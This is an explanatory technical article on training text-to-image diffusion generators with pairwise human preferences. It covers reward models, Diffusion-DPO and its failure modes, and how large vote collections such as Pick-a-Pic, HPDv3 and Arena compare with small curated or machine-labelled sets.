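# Training image generators on pairwise human preferences: what data it needs and how it fails

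## How image generators are trained on winner–loser pairs

Preference training is a late stage in building text-to-image generators, the programs that turn a written prompt into a picture. It uses winner–loser pairs, which are pairs of images for the same prompt. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or a user of an image app, has marked the image they prefer in each pair. Training on many such pairs shifts the generator towards pictures like the winners and away from those like the losers.

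Image researchers borrowed the idea from language models, which developers had already tuned on people's choices between two answers, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026). Developers can use the pairs to tune an image generator in two ways. They can first train a reward model, a separate network that scores any image with its prompt, and then tune the generator to score well. Or they can train the generator directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Many of the published experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5), an open generator from 2022, and SDXL, its larger successor from 2023, so much of the evidence concerns old models.

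### What the main training teaches

Nearly all of these generators are diffusion models: they learn to remove noise from a picture step by step. The main training runs over a huge store of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. The training program takes a picture x₀, picks a noise level t at random and mixes in random static ε:

xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + sₜ·ε

The weights aₜ and sₜ set the mix of picture and static in xₜ, which is the clean picture at the lowest noise level and pure static at the highest. The network receives the noisy picture, the caption c and the level t, and outputs a guess at the static, ε̂(xₜ, c, t). Training lowers the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c, t)‖², the sum of the squared differences between the real static and the guess across the picture. To make a new image, the trained network starts from pure static and repeatedly removes a little of the static it predicts, with the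 user's prompt in place of the caption. Flow-matching models are similar, but they predict a direction of travel between static and picture instead of the static itself. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Diffusion-SDPO* that the preference methods below also apply to these models with that one substitution.

The squared error doesn't measure whether people like an image. A badly lit snapshot with a careless caption counts as much as a fine photograph, and the network lowers its error by reproducing both in roughly the proportions found on the web. Web-scale training sets get little curation, as Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) point out in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, so a newly trained generator's images differ from what most people would choose. Prompt faithfulness, meaning how fully the image shows what the prompt asked for, suffers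 for the same reason. Lamba and colleagues trace wrong object counts and colours to an objective that tracks how likely an image is, not whether it follows an unusual request. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, add that the main training also misses aesthetic preference and consistency of style.

### From votes to scores

Comparisons carry the missing information, but only in the form "this one over that one". To train on them, developers need a rule that links choices to numbers, and almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every image has a score r for its prompt, and that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

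P(winner beats loser) = σ( r(xʷ, c) − r(xˡ, c) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here xʷ is the winner, xˡ is the loser and c is the prompt. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores differ by 1, σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, so the higher-scoring image wins 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Adding 10 to every score would change none of these chances. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, warns against reading them as absolute measurements. The model is also a strong simplification because it gives each image and prompt pair a single score, so it cannot represent two annotators who judge by different standards.

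Win rates and Elo ratings are two common measures based on pairwise comparisons. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model's image beats another's, so 50% means no difference. The judges can be people or models. Jiang and colleagues use reward models to score images from the tuned and untuned generators, and count how often the tuned one scores higher. An Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, condenses many pairwise votes among many models into one number for each model. Elo ratings are rescaled Bradley–Terry scores. On the chess scale, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and 400 points means 91%. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), which ranked text generators from human votes, used a slightly different scale, on which a 100-point lead meant 73%. Ratings are relative to the other models in the pool, so if every generator improved by the same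 amount, no rating would change.

### Fitting a reward model and putting it to work

A reward model usually starts life as a network that can already relate pictures to text. Developers show it both images of a pair, read off two scores, and adjust the network to lower this loss, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*:

loss = −log σ( r(xʷ, c) − r(xˡ, c) )

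Suppose the network scores the winner 0.2 and the loser 1.2. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the actual outcome a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the gap so that the winner leads by 1.0, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. This method is logistic regression on score differences.

Annotators often cannot choose between two images, and the plain Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, dropped the ties, about 12% of a public collection of votes, and kept 851,293 pairs. *MAUVE Scores* gave each tie to one side at random. A more careful option is to extend the formula to include ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, argues that the plain model often puts a sizeable score gap between two clips that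 annotators found equal. Its reward model uses a version of Bradley–Terry with a tie parameter k, which must exceed 1 and which the paper sets to 5. In the usual form of that extension, the chance of an outright win is eʳʷ / (eʳʷ + k·eʳˡ), where rʷ and rˡ are the two scores, and the chance of a tie is the probability that remains after subtracting both sides' chances of an outright win. With k = 5, two items with equal scores tie two times in three, so a tied vote becomes evidence that the scores are close. It is less clear how much this helps with real annotators, since *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties but had no human-labelled data with ties to test on.

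The simplest way to use a trained reward model is to rank the generator's images. The generator makes, say, sixteen images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, but it multiplies the computation for every request and doesn't improve the generator itself.

A second use of the reward model is to calculate which small changes to an image would raise its score, which is possible because the reward model is a neural network. Methods such as DRaFT and AlignProp work backward from the finished image through the denoising steps to calculate how to adjust the generator's weights. Retracing these steps takes a lot of memory. To reduce this, DRaFT can retrace only the last few steps, while AlignProp trains only small add-on modules and recomputes intermediate results when it needs them. In the survey by Lamba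 and colleagues, these methods reach high scores faster than reinforcement learning does, but they can overfit to the reward model if they run too long.

In online reinforcement learning the reward model only hands out scores. The generator makes new images, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average score − β · KL(p, p₀)

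where p is the generator in training and p₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀ and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of moving. Without such a price the generator tends to find images that score well and look bad, which is reward hacking.

A single score arrives after dozens of denoising steps and does not identify which steps were responsible for it. Methods such as Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO (both 2025) make the training signal less noisy by comparing each image's score with the average for its group. If four images for one prompt score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so training raises the probability of the steps that led to the 3, lowers it for the steps that led to the 1, and leaves the others alone. The usual sampler for flow-matching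 models always turns the same starting noise into the same image, which leaves no alternative steps to explore. Flow-GRPO therefore adds randomness to each step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images.

### Training on the pairs directly

DPO needs neither a reward model nor newly sampled images. It starts from the same objective that online reinforcement learning maximises, which has an exact solution. The optimal generator multiplies the reference model's probability for each image by e^(r/β), where r is the image's score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If one image scores β higher than another, its probability relative to the other becomes about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model.

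The useful step is to read this backwards. If the best generator follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best generator:

r(x, c) = β · log( p(x) / p₀(x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both images in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

loss = −log σ( β · log( p(xʷ) / p₀(xʷ) ) − β · log( p(xˡ) / p₀(xˡ) ) )

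A language model assigns a probability to every word, so the probability of its whole output can be computed directly. A diffusion model doesn't directly provide the probability of a finished image. Countless denoising paths lead to the same image, and its probability is the sum over all of them, as Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*.

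Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets around this with a series of approximations. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) outlines them. The method first compares whole denoising paths instead of the finished images that the original loss compares. Jensen's inequality, a standard fact about averages of curved functions, then lets it work on one random noise level at a time, though it now minimises an upper bound on the loss. Sampling real denoising paths would take a lot of computation, so the method adds noise to the finished image and treats the result as a point on the path. Each denoising step has a bell-shaped distribution, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a negative squared distance, so log-probabilities become the same kind of squared error that the main training already computes.

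The result, in the form that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) print in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, has four errors in it:

loss = −log σ( −βT · ( (W − W₀) − (L − L₀) ) )

- W = ‖εʷ − ε̂(xₜʷ, c, t)‖² is the squared error of the generator in training when it guesses the noise in the winner.
- W₀ = ‖εʷ − ε̂₀(xₜʷ, c, t)‖² is the reference model's squared error on the same noisy picture, with ε̂₀ as the reference model's guess.
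- L = ‖εˡ − ε̂(xₜˡ, c, t)‖² and L₀ = ‖εˡ − ε̂₀(xₜˡ, c, t)‖² are the same two errors for the loser.
- xₜʷ and xₜˡ are the winner and the loser after the addition of noise εʷ and εˡ at level t, and c is their prompt.
- T is the number of noise levels, β sets how closely the generator must stay to the reference model, and σ is the sigmoid.

Training averages this loss over pairs, noise levels and random noise. W − W₀ is the change in the winner's error since preference training began, and L − L₀ is the change in the loser's. The loss falls when W − W₀ decreases relative to L − L₀. According to Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, this is intended to make the generator better at denoising winners and worse at denoising losers, which makes it more likely to produce images like the winners.

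DPO is simple and takes little compute, which explains its popularity. Kim and colleagues object that the noisy pictures used in training come from finished images and never from the steps the generator itself would take. Lamba and colleagues add that a fixed set of pairs loses relevance as the generator changes, whereas a reward model can score new images for new prompts. The most serious problem, though, is in the loss.

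### A falling loss and a worse fit to the winner

The loss depends only on the difference between two changes. Two possible training outcomes, both with a scale factor βT of 100, illustrate this.

| | Start | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the winner's error, W − W₀ | 0 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Change in the loser's error, L − L₀ | 0 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| First change minus second | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
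| Multiplied by −100 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss, −log σ of that number | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

In case A the generator has learned what its developers wanted. In case B it denoises the winner worse than it did before preference training, but the loss is the same as in case A because its denoising of the loser has worsened even more. It is also easier to keep lowering the loss as in case B, because squared error can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) reports that the loser's share of the training signal grows over time and destabilises training, and it modifies its loss to keep the winner's and loser's shares balanced.

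Fu and colleagues observed case B when they trained SD 1.5 with the standard loss and tracked both errors. The gap between the errors widened as intended, but both tended to rise, and prolonged training produced images with oversaturated colours and texture artifacts. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models, where DPO lowered the average likelihood of the preferred answers along with that of the rejected ones. *PrefPI* (2026), which applies the diffusion loss to control policies, found repeated rounds of training unstable for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues trained a tiny diffusion model on points in eight clusters, half of them labelled good. DPO missed the ideal distribution and, with long enough training, collapsed.

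The remedy that Fu and colleagues propose follows from asking why the loser drags the winner along. Let gʷ be the gradient of the winner's error, meaning the direction of change that raises it fastest, and gˡ the gradient of the loser's. Standard training steps against gʷ and along gˡ. If the two point in similar directions, as they may when two images of the same prompt resemble each other, the step along gˡ raises the winner's error too. So they multiply the loser's part of the step by a factor λ. To a first approximation the winner's error does not rise as long as

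λ ≤ ‖gʷ‖² / (gʷ · gˡ)

where gʷ · gˡ is the dot product, positive when the two gradients share a direction. If it is zero or negative the loser does no harm and λ stays at 1. To save computing, the method takes gradients with respect to the network's output instead of its millions of weights, and shrinks λ by a further safety margin to allow for the mismatch. This costs almost nothing: a training step took 184 seconds, against 183 without the safeguard.

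The measured benefit depends heavily on the generator. On SD 1.5, the average score from ImageReward, a reward model fitted to 137,000 human comparisons, was −0.05 before tuning, 0.17 with plain DPO and 0.62 with the safeguard. Averaged over five automatic scorers, the safeguarded version beat plain DPO in 67.9% of comparisons. On SDXL, the safeguard raised the ImageReward score only from 1.016 to 1.033. Fu and colleagues evaluated released checkpoints where these existed but trained the safeguarded version themselves, so some of the SD 1.5 gain may come from the retraining. The rising error on winners in plain DPO lowers image quality, and lowers it more the longer training runs, but plain DPO still beat the untuned SD 1.5 in 66.75% of comparisons on the same scorers.

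Kang and colleagues argue that a fixed reference model stops the generator from exploring. But when they replaced it with the current generator every 32 training steps, the images degraded badly. They therefore let the reference model change until it had drifted a set distance from the original, and gave more weight to the early denoising steps, which set a picture's layout. On SD 1.5, the average win rate over the untuned generator rose from 69.4% to 78.8%. The same laboratory trained both versions.

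### What the loser adds

Because training on the losers causes these problems, a developer might drop them and continue ordinary noise-prediction training on the winners alone. Several papers include this as a baseline, usually called supervised fine-tuning. The table gives average ImageReward scores, which are comparable only within a row.

| Generator and source | Untuned | Winners only | DPO |
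|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, Li and colleagues | 0.511 | 0.583 | 0.758 |
| SDXL, Fu and colleagues | 0.905 | 0.853 | 1.016 |
| SD 1.5, Li and colleagues | −0.148 | 0.495 | 0.075 |
| SD 1.5, Fu and colleagues | −0.047 | 0.662 | 0.171 |

Training on the losers as well as the winners helps SDXL a lot. In Li and colleagues' results, DPO gained more than three times as much as training on winners alone. On a separate aesthetic score, DPO stayed level with the untuned generator, while the winners-only version fell slightly below it. In Fu and colleagues' results, training on winners alone made SDXL worse.

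On SD 1.5 the order reverses, and fine-tuning on winners alone beats DPO by a wide margin. Kang and colleagues, who trained both versions themselves, also found this. Their average win rates over the untuned generator were 76.8% for winners only and 69.4% for DPO. Even the safeguarded DPO of Fu and colleagues only roughly matches fine-tuning on winners.

The most likely explanation is the source of the images. All these experiments used the same public votes, and Li and colleagues note that the pictures came from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a tuned descendant of SD 1.5. The winners are better than what SD 1.5 can make, so copying them already improves it a lot, but SDXL gains little because they are about as good as its own pictures or worse. The comparison is still useful for SDXL, since it shows which of two mediocre pictures people prefer. If this is right, the loser matters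 more as the generator gets better relative to its training images, and old collections of votes will remain somewhat useful for DPO after they stop being useful for imitation. None of these papers tested this directly, and the scores come from reward models that were themselves fitted to human votes.

A loser's effect on training also depends on how it lost. *TeleBoost* (2026), on video, argues that losers are useful because they let training suppress particular faults, such as frozen frames and warped shapes, which imitating good clips cannot easily penalise. But DPO pushes the generator away from the whole losing image, including anything good in it. *VIBE* (2026), on image editing, guards against this by keeping only pairs whose winner both follows the editing instruction more closely and has fewer visual artifacts.

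### Competing views on the data

Researchers disagree about how many pairs training needs and whose judgments the pairs should record. Some developers collect millions of human votes. According to Karthik and colleagues, SD3-Medium, a generator from 2024, was trained with DPO on three million human preferences. They favour synthetic labels, meaning preferences supplied by a model, and put the cost of a machine-labelled collection at about $200, compared with nearly $50,000 for a human-voted one of similar size. Chen and colleagues think that a few good examples provide most of the benefit. They used 512 pairs, each a real photograph and a copy with its main subject badly repainted, and matched or beat DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs on nearly every automatic score. Pham and colleagues favour mixing the two kinds of label, with a small human-labelled share to correct the machine's systematic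 errors. Another complaint is about the vote itself, because the two images in a pair often differ in style, artifacts and content at once. Su and colleagues argue that a reward model can then predict the winner from looks alone, without checking what the picture shows. *Beyond Binary Preference* therefore replaces the single vote with separate judgments of different qualities.

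## The case for very large collections of human votes

A developer can learn little from one vote, which is the starting point of the argument for collecting millions. If 60% of people would choose image A over image B, a developer would need about 90 votes to establish that preference from that pair alone. For a 55% preference, the number rises to about 380. Training can work with far fewer votes per pair because a reward model pools evidence across pairs. For example, the model can learn that people dislike a sixth finger from single votes on a thousand different pictures of hands. Some voters will be careless, but careless votes fall on both sides and largely cancel out.

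Training needs many votes because votes are noisy, and the votes must cover many different prompts because people's requests vary. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) quotes two requests from Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models. One was for a round, ultra-modern logo for a YouTube channel, and the other was for a colouring page with a mandala of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. The dramatic lighting that improves a fantasy portrait would ruin a colouring page. A few thousand votes, most of them on portraits, give a reward model little evidence about what makes a good image for either request.

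Supporters also want the votes to come from the people who wrote the prompts. Kirstain, Polyak et al. (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, asked friends and colleagues to predict which image a prompt's author had chosen. They scored 68.0% on a measure where random guessing scores 56.8% and a prediction earns half a point if either it or the author's choice, but not both, is a tie. The paper's explanation is that a prompt often leaves out part of what its author has in mind, and a hired annotator never sees that part. The researchers' reward model, PickScore, reached 70.5%, which they call superhuman, but with only 500 test examples the 2.5-point lead is within sampling error. The low human score is more useful, because it suggests that paying strangers to judge other people's prompts loses information.

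The last part of the argument is that votes go out of date as generators improve and their typical faults change. Even a collection that covered everything people complained about in 2023 would miss the new faults of a 2026 model. So a developer needs a steady supply of votes as well as a large one, and a popular website can provide that more easily than a labelling project with an end date.

### How researchers collected the votes

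Pick-a-Pic, the source of the public votes in the DPO experiments described earlier, was collected through a web app. A user typed a prompt, received two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user kept choosing until they changed the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They required a Gmail or Discord login, banned people who voted implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app, and capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit they raised from time to time. They gathered 968,965 rankings on 66,798 prompts from 6,394 users, or about 150 per user. Their own experiments used a filtered version with 583,747 training examples.

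*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used trained annotators from a professional labelling company. The team took prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. To avoid near-duplicates, they represented each prompt as a vector, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours, and favoured prompts with many unselected neighbours. This gave 10,000 prompts with four to nine images each. An annotator rated every image for its match to the prompt, freedom from errors and harmlessness, then sorted the images into five slots from best to worst. Each slot held at most two images, and two images in the same slot counted as a tie. Inspectors checked the work and sent invalid annotations to someone else. After two months the team had 8,878 valid prompts and 136,892 pairs.

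*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) draws on HPDv2, a collection of 798,090 pairwise choices between images. Fifty contractors labelled the images and seven others checked the labels. None had special training in art. For the training data, one person ranked each group of four images, and the 107,515 rankings gave 645,090 pairwise choices. The other 153,000 came from the test data, which covered 400 prompts with nine or ten images each. Ten people ranked each of those groups.

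In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) extended this collection into HPDv3, which has 1.17 million pairs and 1.08 million images. Their main addition was 57,759 high-quality real photographs. They gathered these from the web in 12 categories, keeping only the top tenth of each category by an automatic aesthetic score. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) then described each photograph, and generators made new pictures from the description, so that annotators could compare a generated picture with a good photograph of the same thing. Between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair, and the team trained only on pairs where the verdict was nearly unanimous. The team also collected 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, along with the choices its users had made on Discord.

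Arena has the largest of these collections. Its visitors write a prompt, compare two images without knowing which models made them, and vote. Ban and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that runs the site, removed careless voters and poor prompts and kept about five million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026. The images came from more than 100 generators.

| Collection | Who chose | Form of the judgment | Pairs | Source of the images |
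|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues | 6,394 app users | One of two, or a tie | 968,965 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike, early SDXL |
| ImageReward, Xu and colleagues | Trained annotators | Ranking of 4 to 9 images | 136,892 | DiffusionDB |
| HPDv2, Wu and colleagues | 57 contractors | Ranking of 4 images (9 or 10 in the test data) | 798,090 | Nine generators and everyday photographs |
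| HPDv3, Ma and colleagues | 9 to 19 annotators per new pair, plus Midjourney users | Mostly one of two | 1.17 million | 16 generators, Midjourney and selected photographs |
| Arena, Ban and colleagues | Website visitors | Blind choice between two | About 5 million | More than 100 generators |

### Pairs from one ranking are not independent

The pair counts in this table are not comparable with each other. Ranking four images A, B, C and D yields six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Six separate votes could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but a ranking of four images can come out in only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, because someone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. The three comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other three. The effect grows with the number of images. Ranking nine images yields 36 pairs, but the eight comparisons between neighbours determine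 the other 28.

The six pairs also share an annotator. If that person misread the prompt, dislikes anime or was tired that afternoon, the same mistake or taste affects all six. Each image also appears in three pairs, so one odd picture influences half of them. Statisticians correct for such clustering with an effective sample size:

effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of pairs, m is the number of pairs in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between pairs in the same cluster, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they repeat each other. Nobody has published ρ for HPDv2. If it were 0.3, each ranking of four images would count as 6 / 2.5 = 2.4 independent pairs, and the 645,090 training pairs would count as about 258,000. The formula still treats different rankings as independent, but the same 50 labellers made all of them, averaging about 2,150 each. A preference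 those 50 people share won't average out, however many rankings they make. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may carry the biases of 57 annotators.

Pick-a-Pic has a milder version of the problem. The winning image stays on the screen, so consecutive votes share an image as well as a user and a prompt. A user who likes one picture may vote for it ten times in a row. But 6,394 users are much harder to bias in one direction than 50, which is the main statistical advantage of an app over a hired team. Arena's votes share this advantage to the extent that they come from many different visitors.

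### Coverage

A large collection doesn't guarantee a variety of prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic came from 4.7% of its prompts, each of which occurred more than 50 times. In the training set of 583,747 examples, that is roughly 1,800 prompts with about 115 examples each, while the other prompts average about 11. Kirstain and colleagues compensated during training by weighting each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, so a prompt with 100 examples counts about as much as a prompt with one. This stops the reward model from specialising in a few popular prompts, but it doesn't add new prompts, and the hundredth vote on a prompt adds very little. HPDv3 instead avoids the problem in the dataset itself by allowing no more than 50 images per prompt.

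Prompts can also be repetitive in style. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention ArtStation, a portfolio site for artists. Early users of Stable Diffusion had found that such words made pictures look better. Wu and colleagues argue that it is unfair to judge other generators on these words, because a model that never saw them in training can't respond to them. They therefore had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence. Some of the rewritten prompts no longer match what the user requested. In their own example, a user had asked for a Star Wars portrait of Robert Redford as the character Jacen Solo, and the rewritten prompt leaves Redford out. The labels are still consistent, because the annotators judged images made from the rewritten prompts. The researchers also name logos and graphic design as subjects they overlooked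 in their data. HPDv3 matches its 12 categories, which include design and products, to the proportions in a collection of Midjourney users' prompts.

A collection also needs images from several generators, because a reward model fitted to one family of generators may learn that family's quirks instead of what people like. HPDv2 allows a direct check for this, because its training images come from four generators and a set of photographs, while its test images include five further generators. Ties matter more as generators improve, since two images from strong models are often equally good. In Pick-a-Pic's pilot, Kirstain and colleagues compared a choice among four images, a forced choice between two, and a choice between two with ties allowed. The version with ties gave the best user engagement and the highest agreement between annotators. In training, they set the target for a tie at 50%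 for each image, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Some pairs should come from a model as good as the one in training, which is the hardest requirement to meet. Online reinforcement learning compares images from a single generator, but most older pairs set one generator against another, and the better one often wins by a wide margin. *HPSv3++* (2026) argues that relying on such pairs can encourage reward hacking. It used Qwen-Image, a recent generator that HPDv3 does not include, to make six images for each of 185,000 prompts. Annotators compared images made for the same prompt, which gave about 212,000 pairs after filtering.

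In the paper, the spread of HPSv3's scores within a group of a generator's images fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during reinforcement learning. A smaller spread gives the generator a weaker training signal. But the images also became more alike, so an accurate reward model might have shown some decline too. The new reward model's spread rose from 1.23 to 2.67, but its training is designed to increase the spread, so the rise is not evidence of better judgment. Its accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs is stronger evidence, at 86.7% against 76.9% for HPSv3. The two models differ in their training pairs, underlying network and training method, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

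### Does a larger collection make a better reward model?

In one of the few controlled tests, Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on datasets of different sizes and measured how often it picked the image annotators preferred.

| Prompts in the training set | Accuracy with BLIP | Accuracy with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.07% | – |
| 2,000 | 63.18% | – |
| 4,000 | 64.71% | 61.87% |
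| 8,000 | 65.14% | 62.98% |

BLIP and CLIP are the image-and-text networks that the reward models started from. Accuracy rises at every step, but using eight times as many prompts added only 2.07 points, while switching from CLIP to BLIP at 8,000 prompts added 2.16. If the 6,399 test comparisons were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. But they come from rankings of only 466 prompts, so the true margin is probably wider. The differences between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate figures because every model was tested on the same pairs. The upward trend is plausible, but the results in the table aren't enough to establish its shape.

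Comparisons between collections are harder to interpret. PickScore predicted Pick-a-Pic users' choices better than ImageReward did (70.5% against 61.1%), and its training set was more than four times as large. But an earlier scorer called HPS also beat ImageReward on this test, with 66.7%, after training on only about 25,000 choices from a Discord channel. Those choices, like the ones in the test, came from people using image generators for their own purposes. On ImageReward's own test, ImageReward beats both. Kirstain and colleagues say they did not separate the effect of size from the effects of network design and data source. The pattern suggests similarity between training and test data matters at least as much as size.

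Ma and colleagues provide better evidence, because they changed the network and the data separately. Older reward models were much less accurate on Ma and colleagues' new test pairs than on HPDv2's. PickScore's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 65.6%, and that of HPSv2, the reward model fitted to HPDv2, fell from 83.3% to 65.3%. The table gives accuracy on the new pairs for a large version of CLIP and for Qwen2-VL-7B, a much larger vision-language model. The mixture in the last column has 1.5 million pairs from HPDv3, HPDv2, Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney.

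| Network | Fitted to HPDv2 | Fitted to the new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.6% | 76.9% |

The larger and newer mixture didn't improve CLIP, and the larger network gained only about one point with the old data, but the two changes together added more than 11 points. Small networks may lack the capacity to use extra votes, which would explain why work with them found modest returns. The result also means that a developer can't judge the value of a large collection from experiments with a weak reward model.

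The same paper's results suggest that the gain came more from coverage than from size. When the researchers trained the larger network on ImageReward's pairs alone, it scored 65.5% on ImageReward's test. With the full mixture, which had roughly ten times as many pairs, it scored 66.8%. On Pick-a-Pic's test, the mixture added 2.2 points over Pick-a-Pic's data alone, and on HPDv2's test it added 3.1 points over HPDv2's data alone. On HPDv3's test, it added at least 10 points over any of the three older collections. A million extra pairs made little difference on kinds of images already covered by the reward model's training data, but a large difference on new kinds. Part of that large difference arose because the HPDv3 training and test pairs came from the same annotation process.

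Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models for text, reports training a separate reward model on each of nearly all the popular open preference datasets, and another on all of them combined. None did as well as a model trained on the paper's own curated mixture. The paper concludes that adding more pairs is not enough, which is compatible with wanting very many votes but not with accepting every vote available.

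### Arena's size experiment

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better images. To test this, Ban and colleagues trained the open generator FLUX.2-dev against four versions of their reward model, each trained on a different number of votes from their collection. They then compared each resulting generator with the original on 1,000 prompts. The reward in all four runs also included the same automatic checks on prompt faithfulness.

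| Votes the reward model had seen | Approximate training updates | Win rate over the base generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 97 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 484 | 0.611 |
| 5.6 million | 5,430 | 0.642 |

This is the best public evidence that millions of votes help a current image generator. The direction of the curve supports large collections, but the curve is weaker evidence than it looks.

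The four reward models are checkpoints of a single training run, saved at different points in one pass through the votes. Each update used 1,032 pairs, so the 10,000-vote version had barely begun training, with only about ten updates. A developer who had only 10,000 votes would go through them several times and adjust the learning rate. The first row is therefore weak evidence of how good a 10,000-vote reward model could be. The experiment also can't separate the effect of more distinct votes from the effect of more training.

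The judge was a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared each pair of images twice with the order swapped. Its verdicts may not match people's, or even another model's. The researchers ran the same recipe with PickScore in place of their own reward model. The version trained on Arena's votes had the higher win rate when Gemini judged (0.642 to 0.581), but the PickScore version did when GPT-5.4 judged (0.611 to 0.561). PickScore was trained on fewer than 600,000 examples of 2023 images, so by GPT-5.4's judgments a much smaller and older collection did better. The gap between the judges is larger than the whole gain from increasing the votes from 100,000 to 5.6 million. Arena's visitors did rate a generator trained with the recipe 57 Elo points above its base, but the comparison of collection sizes relied on Gemini alone.

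Chance may also explain some of the gains. The margin of error on the final win rate is about 2.5 points either way, and the others should be similar. The 7-point rise from 10,000 to 100,000 votes is clearly larger than that, but the 3.1-point rise from 500,000 to 5.6 million is borderline. These margins account only for the choice of test prompts. The researchers trained each version once, with one random seed, so nobody knows how much the win rate would vary between runs.

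The flat stretch between 100,000 and 500,000 votes could therefore be due to chance. If the win rate rose steadily from 0.607 to 0.642 with the logarithm of the number of votes, it would be about 0.621 at 500,000. The measured 0.611 is only one point lower, well within the margin of error. On this reading, the win rate rises by about two points for every tenfold increase in votes, without a plateau, and another two points would take more than 50 million votes.

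A second possibility is that the plateau is real and the reward model learned the widely shared preferences first. Dislike of mangled hands and muddy colours shows up in votes on nearly every subject, so 100,000 votes may be plenty to learn it. Further votes would then help mostly with unusual requests, and only once the collection held enough examples of each. This explanation best supports collecting millions of votes. A less favourable explanation is that something else, such as the automatic checks or the training method, was limiting the generator, so a better reward model could no longer improve the images much. The final rise could also have happened because the later votes were newer, rather than because there were more of them. If training went through the votes in date order, only the last checkpoint had been trained on votes about the newest generators.

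The test prompts make it hard to choose between these readings. Ban and colleagues filtered out very short prompts, non-English prompts and prompts that depended on little-known names. They did this because training on 100,000 unfiltered prompts gave a win rate 3.6 points lower than training on 10,000 filtered ones. But the filter removed many of the unusual requests that a very large collection is supposed to cover, so the experiment may understate the value of the later votes. A fairer test would fit separate reward models to random samples of each size, train each one fully, and have people judge the results on common and rare requests separately.

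## The case for small curated sets and machine-labelled pairs

A vote between two images ranks them but doesn't record whether either is good. Suppose one portrait has a sixth finger and the other has waxy skin and an orange cast. An annotator who minds the finger more will choose the waxy portrait, and training will move the generator towards waxy skin. Chen and colleagues found winners like this in Pick-a-Pic, some with garbled details and others with unnatural colours throughout. More votes on the same pictures would only confirm which flaw people mind less. On this view, the quality of the images limits training more than the number of votes does, and a few pairs with excellent winners can improve a generator more than a million pairs with mediocre ones.

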